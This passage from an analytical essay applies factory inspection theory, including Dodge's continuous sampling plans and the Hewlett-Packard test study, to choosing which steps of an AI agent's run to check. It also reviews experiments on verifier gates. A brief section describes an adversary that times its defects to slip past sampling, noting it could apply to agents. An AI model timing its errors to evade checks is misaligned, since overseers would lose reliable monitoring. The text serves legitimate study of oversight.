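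The theorem applies when the process is stable, meaning that every item has the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Suppose each of an agent's 20 steps independently has a known 5% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors in the last 16 steps is 0.8, whether a check of the first four finds two errors or none.

A sample gives information about the unchecked steps only if errors are dependent or their probability is uncertain. If the owner knew that exactly one of 20 steps was wrong, finding it would show that the others were correct. If some runs have a higher error rate than others, as in the example with the Beta distribution, finding an error makes further errors in that run more likely.

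Baudin gives an example in which sampling achieves very little. A factory receives 1,000 units a day from a supplier that has delivered a million units so far, three of them defective. He calculates the chance that today's lot contains no defective units, given a sample with none:

| Units sampled | Chance that the rest of the lot has no defects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% |
| 260 | 99.7% |
| 510 | 99.8% |
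| 760 | 99.9% |

The risk falls from 0.4% to 0.3% when the factory inspects about a quarter of the lot, and to 0.1% when it inspects about three quarters. Inspection removes the risk from the inspected units and barely affects the estimate for the others. Baudin recommends automatic gauges built into the production process, which test every part without adding labour or delay. A short script that runs after every edit does the same for an agent, because it brings c close to zero.

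Puntel argues that Mood's theorem counts equally against control charts, the graphs of sample results that factories use to monitor a process. This seems mistaken, because a control chart helps detect when the process has stopped being stable, and the theorem doesn't apply once it has.

### When the error rate drifts

Sampling becomes useful when the error rate can change without the owner noticing. Suppose each of an agent's steps normally has a 1% risk of error, but the risk rises to 20% if the agent loses track of the task. If the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that this has happened, the average risk is 2.9%. That is below the example checker's break-even risk of 3.9%, so a check loses 0.16 units, counting only its benefit to the step being checked.

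If the check finds a real error, however, the chance that the agent has lost track rises from 10% to 69%, and the expected risk of the remaining steps rises to 14%. Checking each of those steps then gains about 1.6 units. The check has a 2.3% chance of catching an error, so it is worthwhile if at least five steps remain. This assumes that the agent's condition doesn't change again and that the owner can tell a real error from a false alarm.

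Baudin uses similar reasoning when he treats a single defective unit as strong evidence that a very good supplier's process has failed. How strong the evidence is depends on how often such failures occur. In his example, a lot has about a 0.4% chance of containing a defect even if nothing has changed. If the supplier's process broke down before one lot in 1,000, and a breakdown always produced a defect, only about one in five lots with a defect would indicate a breakdown. Inspecting the next few lots could still be worthwhile, since the cost of missing a breakdown may be high.

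### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge designed a plan for this situation in 1943. The items come off a production line one after another, and the inspector varies the amount of inspection according to recent results. Shankar and Mohapatra (1994), in *GERT Analysis of Dodge's CSP-1 Continuous Sampling Plan*, describe the procedure, known as CSP-1:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are good. The number i is the clearance number.
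2. Then inspect only a fraction φ of the items, chosen without bias.
3. If a sampled item is defective, return to step 1.
4. Repair every defective item found, or replace it with a good one.

*Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) lists three acceptable ways to choose the sample. If φ = 0.1, for example, the inspector can pick each item with probability φ, pick every tenth item, or pick one at random from every group of ten.

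The average share of items inspected follows from the lengths of the two phases. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that an item is good, and let u be the average number of items in a phase of full inspection. Obtaining one good item takes 1/q items on average. To extend a streak from one length to the next, the inspector needs one more item, and starts again if it is defective. If E is the average number of items needed for a streak of a given length, a streak one longer therefore takes (E + 1)/q. Applying this i times gives:

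u = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁱ = (1 − qⁱ)/(p·qⁱ)

In the sampling phase, each item has probability φp of being both inspected and defective, so the phase lasts an average of v = 1/(φp) items. The inspector looks at φv = 1/p of them. The share inspected over both phases is:

(u + φv)/(u + v) = φ/(φ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The next table uses i = 10 and φ = 0.1. Its last column is the share of items still defective after inspection.

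| Defect rate p | Items per full-inspection phase | Items per sampling phase | Share inspected | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6 | 1,000 | 11% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 13.4 | 200 | 16% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 41.6 | 50 | 51% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2,046 | 20 | 99% | 0.4% |

The inspector doesn't need to know the defect rate p, because the plan automatically inspects more when p is higher. Whatever p is, on average at most about 10% of items are still defective after inspection, and this maximum occurs when p is about 18%. When p is much higher, the plan inspects so many items that a smaller share remains defective.

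The 10% limit depends on the defect rate being constant. Hryniewicz describes Leon White's 1965 result about an "evil demon" who knows when the inspector has switched from full inspection to sampling. The demon makes ten good items to end full inspection, then makes only defective ones until the inspector samples one. That takes ten items on average, so nine defective items reach the customer in an average cycle of 20, a rate of 45%.

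Hryniewicz reports that critics consider this worst case unrealistic, and an ordinary agent doesn't time its errors to avoid inspection. But a similar pattern can occur by accident if the early steps of a task are easy and the later ones hard. For example, an agent might pass ten checks in a row while reading files, so that checks become rare just as it starts changing them.

### CSP-1 in a 20-step run

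For an agent, the rule would be to check every step until ten in a row are right, then check one in ten at random, and return to checking every step after finding an error. In a long run with a 1% error rate, this would mean checking 11% of steps. In a 20-step run, it would mean checking an average of 11.5 steps, or 58%, because at least the first ten are always checked.

To see whether a smaller clearance number helps, suppose four runs in five are safe, with a 1% risk at every step, and one in five is risky, with a 21% risk at every step, so the average risk is still 5%. Assume also that each check has the example checker's net value of 15.3p − 0.6, and that the owner learns whether each checked step was really wrong.

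| Policy | Checks in a safe run | Checks in a risky run | Average gain per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance number 3 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Clearance number 7 | 8.6 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| Clearance number 10 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 5.5 |
| Clearance number 15 | 16.1 | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| Check every step | 20 | 20 | 3.3 |

A clearance number of 3 does worse than checking every step. Three correct steps in a row are common even in a risky run, and inspection then switches to sampling, which checks too few steps to detect the problem. If ten steps remain and each has a 21% risk, sampling one step in ten has a 19% chance of finding any error. On average, sampling misses nine wrong steps for each one it finds, and most 20-step runs don't contain that many.

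A clearance number of 10 is better than checking every step, but it gains far less than the 10.5 units an owner could gain by knowing from the start which runs were risky. A simpler rule does better, gaining 6.3 units: checking stops for good if the first seven checks are clean, and otherwise continues at every step to the end. CSP-1 discards useful evidence, since ten good steps return the agent to sampling even if it has already made errors.

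Hryniewicz's review includes a plan by Belyaev (1975) that keeps more of this evidence. Each defect found during full inspection adds to the number of good items the inspector must see before sampling begins. If the defect rate is at least 1/i (10% for i = 10), the inspector eventually stays on full inspection permanently. This plan seems a better match for agents whose errors cluster in particular runs.

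False alarms are a bigger problem than the table shows. If the agent treats every flag from the example checker as a real error, it needs ten passes in a row before it can begin sampling. A step with a 1% risk has a 10.7% chance of a flag, so only 32% of safe runs would pass the first ten checks. Even in a very long safe run, the agent would check 26% of steps instead of 11%.

In 1951, Dodge and Torrey responded to factory managers who found it disruptive to switch to full inspection after every defect. In their modified plan, CSP-2, the inspector keeps sampling after one defect and returns to full inspection only if another appears among the next k items. This protects poorly against sudden deterioration, so in CSP-3 the inspector also examines the next four items after the defect. An agent could similarly check the next four steps after a flag before changing its policy. In a safe run,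 only about 7% of flags are real errors, so it makes sense to confirm one before acting on it.

The formulas for CSP-1 assume an endless production run, and Hryniewicz cites several papers that correct them for short runs. An owner who runs the same kind of task every day can avoid much of the problem by treating successive runs as one production line, so that the checks on Monday's database queries determine how many of Tuesday's to check. Lieberman and Solomon's multi-level plans (1955) fit this arrangement because the inspector samples less often as the good record grows. Pooling runs works best when the error rate depends on the agent and the type of step. It helps less when each run has its own error rate, because Monday's run is then weak evidence of whether Tuesday's has gone wrong.

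### Where to inspect on a line with several stages

Most products pass through several manufacturing stages and can be inspected after any of them. Inspecting late requires fewer inspections, but by then other work may cover the defect, and the repair costs more. In 1964 Lindsay and Bishop used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last stage, to decide where to inspect.

Leon White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) considers batches of items that pass through a series of stages. At each stage the inspector may examine any number of items and replaces the defective ones. White showed that, under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it. Deming's rule has the same form, but in White's model the choice can differ from stage to stage.

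In this invented example, each of three stages makes 5% of items defective, and inspecting an item costs 0.5 units. Repairing a defect costs 2 units right after the stage that caused it, 6 units one stage later and 18 units two stages later. A defect that reaches a customer costs 60 units.

| Inspect after | Inspections per item | Repairs or losses per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
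| Stages 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Stage 3 only | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| No stage | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

The best plan inspects every item after two of the three stages (1 and 3, or equally well 2 and 3) and no items after the other. For a team that runs an agent on the same kind of task thousands of times, each run corresponds to an item and each kind of step to a stage. If nothing distinguishes one run from another, the team should check a given kind of step in every run or in none. For example, it might test the final patch every time and never check the file searches, which means checking only some of the steps in each run while following an all-or-none rule for each kind of step.

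The number of possible inspection plans grows quickly with the number of stages. White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort on a Production Line* (1969) treats the choice of plan as a shortest-route problem. The same method also works for placing checks between steps with different risks in an agent's run. White gave one version for unlimited inspection effort and one for limited effort, and allowed for irreparable defects, where the factory discards the item. The closest equivalent for an agent is to abandon the run.

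These early models assume that inspectors make no mistakes. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning in a multi-stage manufacturing system* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) reports that many later models do too, and calls the assumption unrealistic. It also reports that most work covers lines in which every item passes through the same stages in order, because defects are easier to track there than where several lines merge. A single agent working through a task resembles the simpler kind of line, while a group of agents that combine their results resembles merging lines.

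### When inspectors make mistakes

Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) allows for imperfect inspection. The best policy at each stage depends on the probability that the item is defective. Usually there is one range of probabilities in which to inspect and one in which not to, but Eppen and Hurst showed that this is not always true.

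If inspection is perfect, there is only one range of defect probabilities in which to inspect, but if it is imperfect there can be several. In the model, the lowest expected cost from any stage onwards is a concave, piecewise linear function of the probability of a defect. A perfect inspection leaves no uncertainty, so the cost of inspecting is a straight line, and the concave cost of not inspecting can be above that line only over a single interval. After an imperfect inspection the item may still be defective, so the cost of inspecting is also a piecewise linear curve, which can cross the cost of not inspecting several times.

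A small example with an agent shows how this happens. An uncaught error costs 100 units, repairs are free and neither check raises false alarms. The agent can have a model review an edit for 3 units, which catches 80% of errors. It can then run a test suite for 5 units, which catches 90% of the errors that remain. With an error probability of p, the expected costs are:

- neither check: 100p
- review only: 3 + 20p
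- tests only: 5 + 10p
- review, then tests if the edit passes: 8 − 2p

Comparing these costs gives the best use of the review at each level of risk:

| Error probability | Best choice | Review the edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.75% | Neither check | No |
| 3.75% to 20% | Review only | Yes |
| 20% to 25% | Tests only | No |
| Above 25% | Both checks | Yes |

When the risk is between 20% and 25%, it justifies the better check but not both. A rule that always reviewed an edit with a risk above 3.75% would be wrong in this range, but it would add at most 0.27 units of cost, less than 4% of the total. A single threshold can therefore be a good approximation. An owner with several checks should still compare combinations of them, since the value of the review depends on whether the tests will run afterwards.

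Ballou and Pazer studied inspector error again in 1982, and other researchers worked out how many times to repeat an unreliable test.

### The Hewlett-Packard study

Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, tried to apply such a model at a Hewlett-Packard factory that made about 50 types of circuit board. Workers assembled each board in a single stage, and then it went through three tests. The in-circuit test measured each component separately, the functional test simulated working conditions, and the system test examined the finished product. Later tests could find subtler defects, but tracing a failure to its source took more effort. Managers estimated that inspection accounted for about half of the manufacturing cost, and they vaguely felt that the factory was testing too much.

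One part of the model determines which tests each type of board should have, and the other determines which measurements should count as a failure. The total cost includes tests, repairs and defects that reach customers.

The best cutoff for the measurements is the point where the probability that a component is bad equals the cost of one more repair divided by the cost of letting one more defect through to the next stage. This matches the agent's threshold for acting on a flag, F/(L − r + F), which reduces to r/L when F = r. Chevalier and Wein assumed F = r, meaning that investigating a false alarm costs as much as repairing a real defect, because most of the work is diagnosis.

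The factory's engineers had observed that about 55% of the components rejected by the in-circuit test were good. To measure the noise, they tested 79 components on ten boards of the same type, ten times on each of three machines. For all four inductors, the measurement variation was larger than the variation between the components, so the test couldn't separate good ones from bad. Only 50 of the 79 components met the researchers' standard for a reliable measurement. Chevalier and Wein concluded that some components should have a new test or none at all. They estimated that new cutoffs would reduce the cost of the in-circuit test by roughly 5%.

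An owner can measure a model's reliability as a checker in the same way, by running it repeatedly on steps whose correctness is known. Repetition reveals random variation, but errors that the checker makes every time show up only in comparison with the known answers.

Chevalier and Wein compared all eight combinations of the three tests for three types of board. They measured savings against the factory's practice of running all three.

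| Board type | Tests in the best plan | Reduction in total inspection cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In-circuit and system | 20% |
| 2 | Functional only | 23% |
| 3 | Functional and system | 6.5% |

No single plan was best for all three boards, because the types and frequency of defects varied between them. Inspection was about half of the manufacturing cost, so the savings were roughly 3–12% of the manufacturing cost.

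These figures come from the model, not from measurements in production. Chevalier and Wein couldn't calculate the fully optimal policy because of two problems with the data.

The first problem was that the factory had always run every test. Its records therefore showed how many defects the system test found after the other two, but not how many it would find if the factory skipped one of them. The researchers had to extrapolate, assuming that the number of missed defects would rise in proportion to the number present. Likewise, if an owner has always checked every step, the logs show how often the check finds errors, but not how many of those errors a later test would catch without the check.

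The second problem was that the estimates of measurement variation could be wrong by about 50% in either direction. Overestimating the variation by just 11% could turn a cutoff meant for components with a 90% chance of being good into one for components with a 20–40% chance. The researchers therefore used a simpler rule, which placed the cutoff where a component was equally likely to be good or bad. The engineers found it easy to understand and used it for some key tests.

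The factory used the model in a limited way for about two years and dropped the in-circuit test for a number of boards. Before the study, managers had been leaning towards more in-circuit tests and fewer functional ones. The engineers believed the changes saved a lot of money, but they couldn't isolate the model's effect on costs or on failures in customers' hands. Product changes later made the model obsolete, and nobody at the factory was available to update it. Agents change faster than circuit boards did, so an owner may have to estimate the quantities again each time the agent gets a new model.

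### Where the analogy breaks

In the classic inspection models, defects do not spread. Chevalier and Wein assumed that a defect affects no more than one measurement at each stage, and White assumed that defects arise independently. An agent bases each step on earlier ones, so a wrong step can make later steps wrong too. Suppose an uncaught error raises the risk of error at every later step from 5% to 15%, and no later step is checked. An error at the first of 20 steps then causes an expected later loss of 19 × 0.1 × 20 = 38 units, on top of its own loss of 20. Checking breaks even at an error probability of 1.3% for the first step and 3.9% for the last. When errors spread this way, an owner who applied a single ratio like k1/k2 to the whole run would check too little at the beginning.

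The factory models of Deming, Dodge and White also assume that a defective item is replaced with a good one, but an agent that redoes a step may get it wrong again. If the checker is perfect but the agent's redo fails with probability ρ and nobody checks it, the break-even error probability becomes c/((1 − ρ)L − r). With the example's costs, this threshold is 2.6% if redoing always works and 5.6% if it fails half the time. If the checker also raises false alarms, a redo can spoil a correct step, as some of the interventions on HotPotQA did. Dodge's limit on remaining defects then no longer holds.

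Another difference favours selective checking. An inspector usually can't distinguish one part in a bin from the rest before checking it, but an agent's owner can see that one step deletes a table and another reads a file, and may also have a score from a gate. The all-or-none result applies to items that look alike, so it is a poor argument against targeting steps that visibly differ.

The most serious difference may be in the inspectors' errors. Chevalier and Wein assumed that a measurement's error is independent of the component's true value and of the errors in other measurements. That is plausible for an electrical instrument, whose errors have different causes from those of the worker who soldered the board. A language model that checks another language model may have learned from similar data and may make similar mistakes.

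Chevalier and Wein counted the factory's boards that failed under warranty and treated each failure as a defect that all three tests had missed. They combined these counts with the engineers' estimates to work out how many defects each test missed. Some agent errors also surface later, as when a customer reports a bug. Others, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks, never surface on their own, so only random checks can reveal them.

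## Experiments comparing checks on every step, some steps and none

The models predict that checking a few steps beats checking all of them when the steps differ in risk and a gate can identify the riskier ones. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this by running different checking policies on the same tasks. The most complete comparison, from Zou and colleagues' coding system SWE-Verifier, covers no checks, checks at every step, checks at every fifth step, checks in particular phases of the work, and checks chosen by a learned gate.

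### A check that compares alternatives

SWE-Verifier uses one small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, as both the gate that scores each proposed action and the selector that ranks the alternatives. When an action scores below a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent generates more candidates, for a total of three, and executes the one the selector scores highest.

Because this kind of check ranks actions instead of detecting errors, what matters is how much the chance of solving the task rises when the agent executes the selected action instead of its first idea. Call this rise g. If L is the cost of an unsolved task and c covers the extra candidates and their scoring, then:

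net value = gL − c

A comparison is worthwhile when g is above c/L. If the candidates are all equally good, g is zero. If the selector ranks them badly, g is negative because the agent swaps a good action for a worse one.

One case shows how hard it can be to rank candidate actions. The agent had to fix a function that decides whether a web address points to a Git or a Mercurial repository, and it had five candidate actions. Two of them, A and B, rewrote the file. Candidate A fixed the reported addresses but still treated every unknown address as Git, which would have failed an existing test. Candidate B would have rejected valid GitHub addresses. Candidate D reran the two reported addresses before changing anything.

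A model that saw only the actions chose A, and one that also saw each action's result chose B. A model that first wrote a checklist chose D, which Zou and colleagues treat as correct. That is open to dispute, because the agent had already run those two addresses and seen the error.

The researchers started with 500 successful runs by two stronger models. At each step they sampled five possible actions from weak and strong models, discarded near-duplicates, ran the rest to see what happened and had GPT-5.6 score them. They then trained three versions of the small model on about 30,000 of these scores. One version gives only a score, another writes scoring criteria and a score in one call, and the third writes the criteria first and scores the action in a separate call.

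### Results on 500 coding tasks

Zou and colleagues tested the policies on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with two agent models, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The costs are multiples of the cost of an unchecked run.

| Policy | MiniMax: solved | Steps checked | Cost | DeepSeek: solved | Steps checked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 0% | 1.00 |
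| Every step, agent's own model selects | 75.3% | 100% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 100% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model selects | 76.4% | 100% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 100% | 2.03 |
| Gate, untrained small model | 76.9% | 12.6% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 8.0% | 1.17 |
| Gate, trained, score only | 76.9% | 0.45% | 1.05 | 73.2% | 3.9% | 1.11 |
| Gate, trained, criteria and score together | 76.9% | 3.4% | 1.14 | 73.9% | 3.5% | 1.08 |
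| Gate, trained, criteria first | 77.2% | 3.4% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 3.6% | 1.13 |
| Three complete runs, a model picks one | 75.9% | – | 3.50 | 74.3% | – | 4.19 |

With MiniMax, the best gate solved 1.73 percentage points more tasks than the unchecked agent and cost 9% more, so each extra solved task cost about as much as 5 runs of the unchecked agent. Checking every step with the small base model gained 0.93 points and cost 126% more, or about 135 such runs for each extra solved task.

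Part of that difference comes from training. The untrained small model gives a cleaner comparison because it was tested both as a gate and selector and as a selector at every step. When it acted as a gate, each extra solved task took the equivalent of about 14 baseline runs, roughly a tenth of what it took when the model selected at every step.

With DeepSeek, the best gate needed about 8 baseline runs for each extra solved task. Checking every step with the small model solved no extra tasks.

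Comparisons help much more at some steps than at others. The best gate triggered about 1.6 comparisons in each MiniMax run, and each raised the chance of solving the task by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Checking every step took about 40 comparisons per run, with an average gain of 0.02 points each. An owner who looked only at the average for checking every step would reject comparisons altogether.

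An unchecked MiniMax agent solves one task per 1.3 runs, so each extra solution from the gate takes about four times as much computing as the average solution. The gate is still worthwhile if an unsolved task costs the owner more than the price of five runs, which is a low threshold when an engineer would otherwise have to finish the work.

When a judge chooses among three complete runs, the success rate depends heavily on the judge. With a perfect judge, which would pick a successful run whenever there was one, MiniMax would solve 82.2% of tasks. With the actual judge it solved 75.9%, barely more than with a single run.

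### Checks at fixed intervals and by phase

Before training the gate, Zou and colleagues ran a preliminary study with MiniMax in which a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, labelled the phase of the work at each step. At the chosen steps, the agent generated five candidates and MiniMax picked one. The last column gives the cost per extra task solved, compared with no checks.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Solved | Cost | Baseline runs per extra solved task |
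|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 | – |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 | 264 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 | No extra tasks |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 | 136 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 | 108 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 | 50 |
| Finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 | 26 |

Checking every fifth step did no better than checking none. Each check compared candidates for the next action only, so the four steps in between went unchecked. A test suite run after every fifth step would cover all five. The rollback formula for the best interval between checks applies only to checks that cover every step since the last one, so it doesn't apply to comparisons of candidate actions.

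Four MiniMax runs on one bug in the astronomy library astropy suggest why it might help to check the final steps. All four found the same repair and reached a state that passed their tests. During the final clean-up, two of them removed or left out a generated file that the repair needed, and their submitted patches failed. A comparison at that point could have saved a nearly finished run.

Telling the agent about the verifier lowered its success rate. When MiniMax knew that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was instructed to vary them, it solved 70.2% of tasks with three candidates and 69.2% with five, about 5 to 6 points below the unchecked agent. Zou and colleagues found that these runs departed most from the usual pattern early on, when the agent normally moves from exploring to fixing. The simple models assume that checking one step leaves the agent's behaviour at other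 steps unchanged, which was not true here.

### How much shorter a run must become

Checks can pay for themselves without solving more tasks if better actions make the run short enough. Zou and colleagues give a formula for this. Let x be the cost of what the agent reads in an unchecked run and y the cost of what it writes. Let s be the share of steps checked, n the number of candidates and z the fraction by which the run becomes shorter. Reading text that the provider has already stored, or cached, costs α times the normal price, and the verifier writes κ times as much as the agent. The cost of a run is then:

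(1 − z) × { x[1 + αs(n − 1)] + y[1 + s(n − 1)] + s(x + κy) } + cost of the gate

The first term in the braces is the cost of the agent's reading, the second the cost of its writing and the third the cost of the verifier's work. Zou and colleagues illustrate the formula with reading that costs four times as much as writing (x = 4y), α = 0.2 and κ = 2. With y = 1, an unchecked run costs 5 units. With three candidates and a check at every step, reading costs 5.6, writing 3 and the verifier 6, for a total of 14.6. The checked run would have to be 66% shorter to cost the same as the unchecked one.

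| Share of steps checked | Shortening needed if the verifier is paid for | Shortening needed if the verifier is free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | 22% | 10% |
| 100% | 66% | 42% |

Checking every step with the agent's own model shortened runs the most, by 17% with MiniMax and 19% with DeepSeek, far short of the 66% needed. The best gate barely changed the length of the runs, so the argument for using it depends on the extra tasks it solved.

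The formula predicts actual costs only roughly. When the small model checks every step with MiniMax, the formula predicts 1.48 times the baseline cost, but the main experiment measured 2.26. The preliminary study measured 1.28 for a similar policy that checked 89% of steps. According to the formula, checking the remaining 11% should add only a few hundredths, so something else differed between the two measurements. At the lower cost, an extra solved task would cost as much as about 55 baseline runs instead of 135, which is still ten times the price of the best gate.

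### How strong the evidence is

The gains in solved tasks are small compared with the noise. The unchecked MiniMax agent's results varied by about 1.4 points between repeated runs, and the best gate's by about 0.9. Assuming three runs of each policy, the MiniMax gain of 1.73 points is a little less than twice its standard error. The DeepSeek gain of 1.67 points is about two and a half times its standard error. All eight gate results in the table are above the unchecked agent's, which supports a real but small effect, although the four results for each agent are not independent because they share a baseline.

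The DeepSeek results are also cleaner because the researchers used one threshold, 0.2, without tuning it. They chose the MiniMax thresholds using 202 of the 500 tasks on which they later reported results, so the MiniMax results may be slightly flattering.

The phase results are less reliable because each comes from a single run through the tasks. Checking the final steps scored between five and six tasks higher than not checking, but the unchecked agent's score varies by about seven tasks from run to run, so the order of the phases could easily be chance. The costs also leave out the model that labelled the phases, which had to examine every step. If its price per word were a tenth of the agent's, reading the history at every step would add about 8% to the cost of a run, using the formula's illustrative prices.

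Treating the small verifier as free also makes the gate look cheaper than it is. If reading cost a twentieth as much for the small model as for the agent, the gate would add about 4% to the cost of a run, and the cost of an extra solved task would rise from about 5 baseline runs to 7.5. Some of the benchmark's tests are also known to be faulty and can fail a correct patch, which adds error to every policy's score and makes differences of one or two points harder to interpret.

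None of these doubts would come close to eliminating the difference in cost. The trained gates added 5% to 14% to the cost of a run, while checking every step added 103% to 299%. Counting the small model's computing would raise both figures, since a selector at every step has to score three candidates each time.

The strongest evidence that more checks can do harm comes from the 202-task subset, where the researchers varied the threshold. The unchecked agent solved 68.5% of these tasks. With the score-only model, it solved 72.3% when candidates were compared at 0.47% of steps and 67.2% when they were compared at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest that the training groups contained clearly different actions, whereas candidates from a single agent often differ only slightly. If so, the model can detect a poor proposal but is bad at choosing between nearly equal ones, so g is close to zero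 or negative at most steps.

A stronger selector may help at the few steps that matter. With the trained gate and a threshold of 0.2, the agent solved 73.3% of the subset when MiniMax made the selection and 72.0% when the small model did, at similar total costs. MiniMax's selections led to shorter runs, which offset much of its price. But both figures varied by more than 2.5 points between runs, so this result is only a reason to test further.

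### Checking the answer or thinking longer

Every policy so far takes the agent's error probability as given. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared checking an answer with using the same amount of computing for a longer first attempt. Their system, SEVRA, works on questions with one final answer, not on an agent's steps. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answers a question, and a gate then decides whether to accept the answer or have the same model test it. The test requires at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem, and the model must keep the answer if all of them pass.

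The gate predicts whether a test will turn a wrong answer into a right one. This matches the finding on ALFWorld that predicting failure is a poor guide to intervening, and that the gate should predict the benefit of intervening instead. The researchers trained it on 2,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on 500 others (MATH500) and, without adjustment, on 1,319 school-level word problems (GSM8K). The first attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, the word fragments models read and write, and the longer one could use up to 8,192.

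| Policy | MATH500: correct | Tokens per question | GSM8K: correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| Check where the gate chooses | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| Longer first attempt, no check | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

The gate sent 48% of the MATH500 answers and 3% of the GSM8K answers for a check, and it matched or beat checking everything on both sets. Its 0.8-point advantage on MATH500 could be chance, but it clearly used fewer tokens. It also clearly reduced the share of questions where a check turned a right answer into a wrong one, from 2.2% to 1.0%.

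The results fit the break-even rule for interventions, in which intervening helps only if the failure rate is above disruption/(recovery + disruption). When the model checked every MATH500 answer, it repaired about 46% of the wrong ones (recovery) and spoiled about 4% of the right ones (disruption), so the threshold is about 8%. Attempts that ran out of tokens were wrong 88% of the time, while those that finished normally were wrong 2% of the time. The rule therefore supports checking only the attempts that ran out of tokens.

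The gate selected about the same share of attempts as had run out of tokens, which was 45% on MATH500 and 2.9% on GSM8K. A simple gate that used no text, only facts such as whether the attempt had finished, scored 75.9% on MATH500 and matched the larger gates on GSM8K. A perfect gate that checked the same share of MATH500 answers would have scored 77.7%, so a better gate could have added little.

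If most failures come from running out of tokens, the obvious remedy is to allow more. The longer first attempt reached 76.0% on MATH500 with 28% fewer tokens than the gate, and on GSM8K it used fewer tokens than even the short attempt. Compared with the short attempt, it used about 4,800 extra tokens for each extra correct MATH500 answer, against about 16,000 for the gate and 23,000 for checking everything. Dip and colleagues conclude that owners should tune the length of the first attempt before adding checks.

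Dip and colleagues left combining a longer first attempt with a gate for future work. The gate would probably add little, because the longer attempt removes many of the failures that the gate was good at spotting. More of the remaining errors would be ones that the model repeats when it checks its work, a type of failure they also observed. The agent and the checker share this blind spot because they are the same model.

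On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. The checks changed 5.9% of all answers from right to wrong and only about 1.8% from wrong to right. At those rates, checking every answer would help only if the model got more than half of the questions wrong. Asking the model five times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 78.4% but used five times as many tokens as a single attempt.

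All three sets test one small model. They provide little evidence about agents whose mistakes spread from step to step. For such agents, finishing a longer train of thought may not prevent an error.

### Checks at the end or every five steps

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested checks on agents that operate computers and websites. The checkers were models that read both images and text, so they could look at the screenshots from a run. They approved too many failed runs. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 63% of failed runs and 3% of successful ones on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs.

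Their remedy, self-grounded verification, has the model describe how people usually do such a task before it sees the agent's work. The model then judges the run using that description. This raised the hit rate on OSWorld to 81% and the false-alarm rate to 8%. On a benchmark where 78% of runs fail, the change catches about 13 more failures for each additional false alarm.

When the checker finds a fault in a live run, the agent receives written feedback and continues. The researchers compared checking at the end of the run with checking every five steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

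| Programs | No checks | Check at the end | Check every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All OSWorld tasks | 22% | 25% | 27% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 33% | 36% | 47% |
| Chrome | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| Tasks across several programs | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 30% | 44% | 41% |
| LibreOffice Impress | 25% | 35% | 29% |
| VS Code | 57% | 62% | 57% |

More frequent checks did better in six of the ten groups of programs and worse in three. Andrade and colleagues attribute the overall gain to the agent's tendency to drift into states that are hard to recover from, which an early check can prevent. The same reasoning supports rollback. But the two-point difference amounts to about seven of the 369 tasks, and the comparison covers only success rates, so it can't show whether the extra checks justified the tokens they used.

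The contrast with the coding results has two likely causes. This checker reviews the run so far, so a check at the fifth step can catch a mistake from the second. The OSWorld agent also failed far more often than MiniMax did, so there was more for a check to catch.

Even so, the agent failed most of the tasks in which a check caught a failure. At the hit rate measured on recorded runs, an end-of-run check would flag a failure in about 63% of tasks, but success rose by only 3 points. Andrade and colleagues describe cases in which the feedback was correct but the agent could not carry it out. In one, the checker told the agent to work out the shipping cost before writing a review, and the agent then made a series of poor moves and never recovered. How well this agent repaired its mistakes limited how much a check could help.

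On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks, the stronger agent could make better use of feedback. It solved 45% of tasks without checks, 46% with the ordinary checker at 1.5 times the tokens, and 54% with self-grounded verification at 2.2 times the tokens. Each extra solved task took additional tokens equal to about 13 baseline runs with self-grounded verification and about 50 with the ordinary checker. Self-grounded verification turned about 10% of tasks from failure to success. It raised false alarms on 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% went from success to failure, because the agent usually repeated its work and arrived at the same answer.

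A checker's accuracy can determine whether it helps. In a simulated task, a robot hung a tool on a stand in 24% of attempts without a checker, 16% with the ordinary checker and 32% with the self-grounded one.

### Agents that know the probabilities

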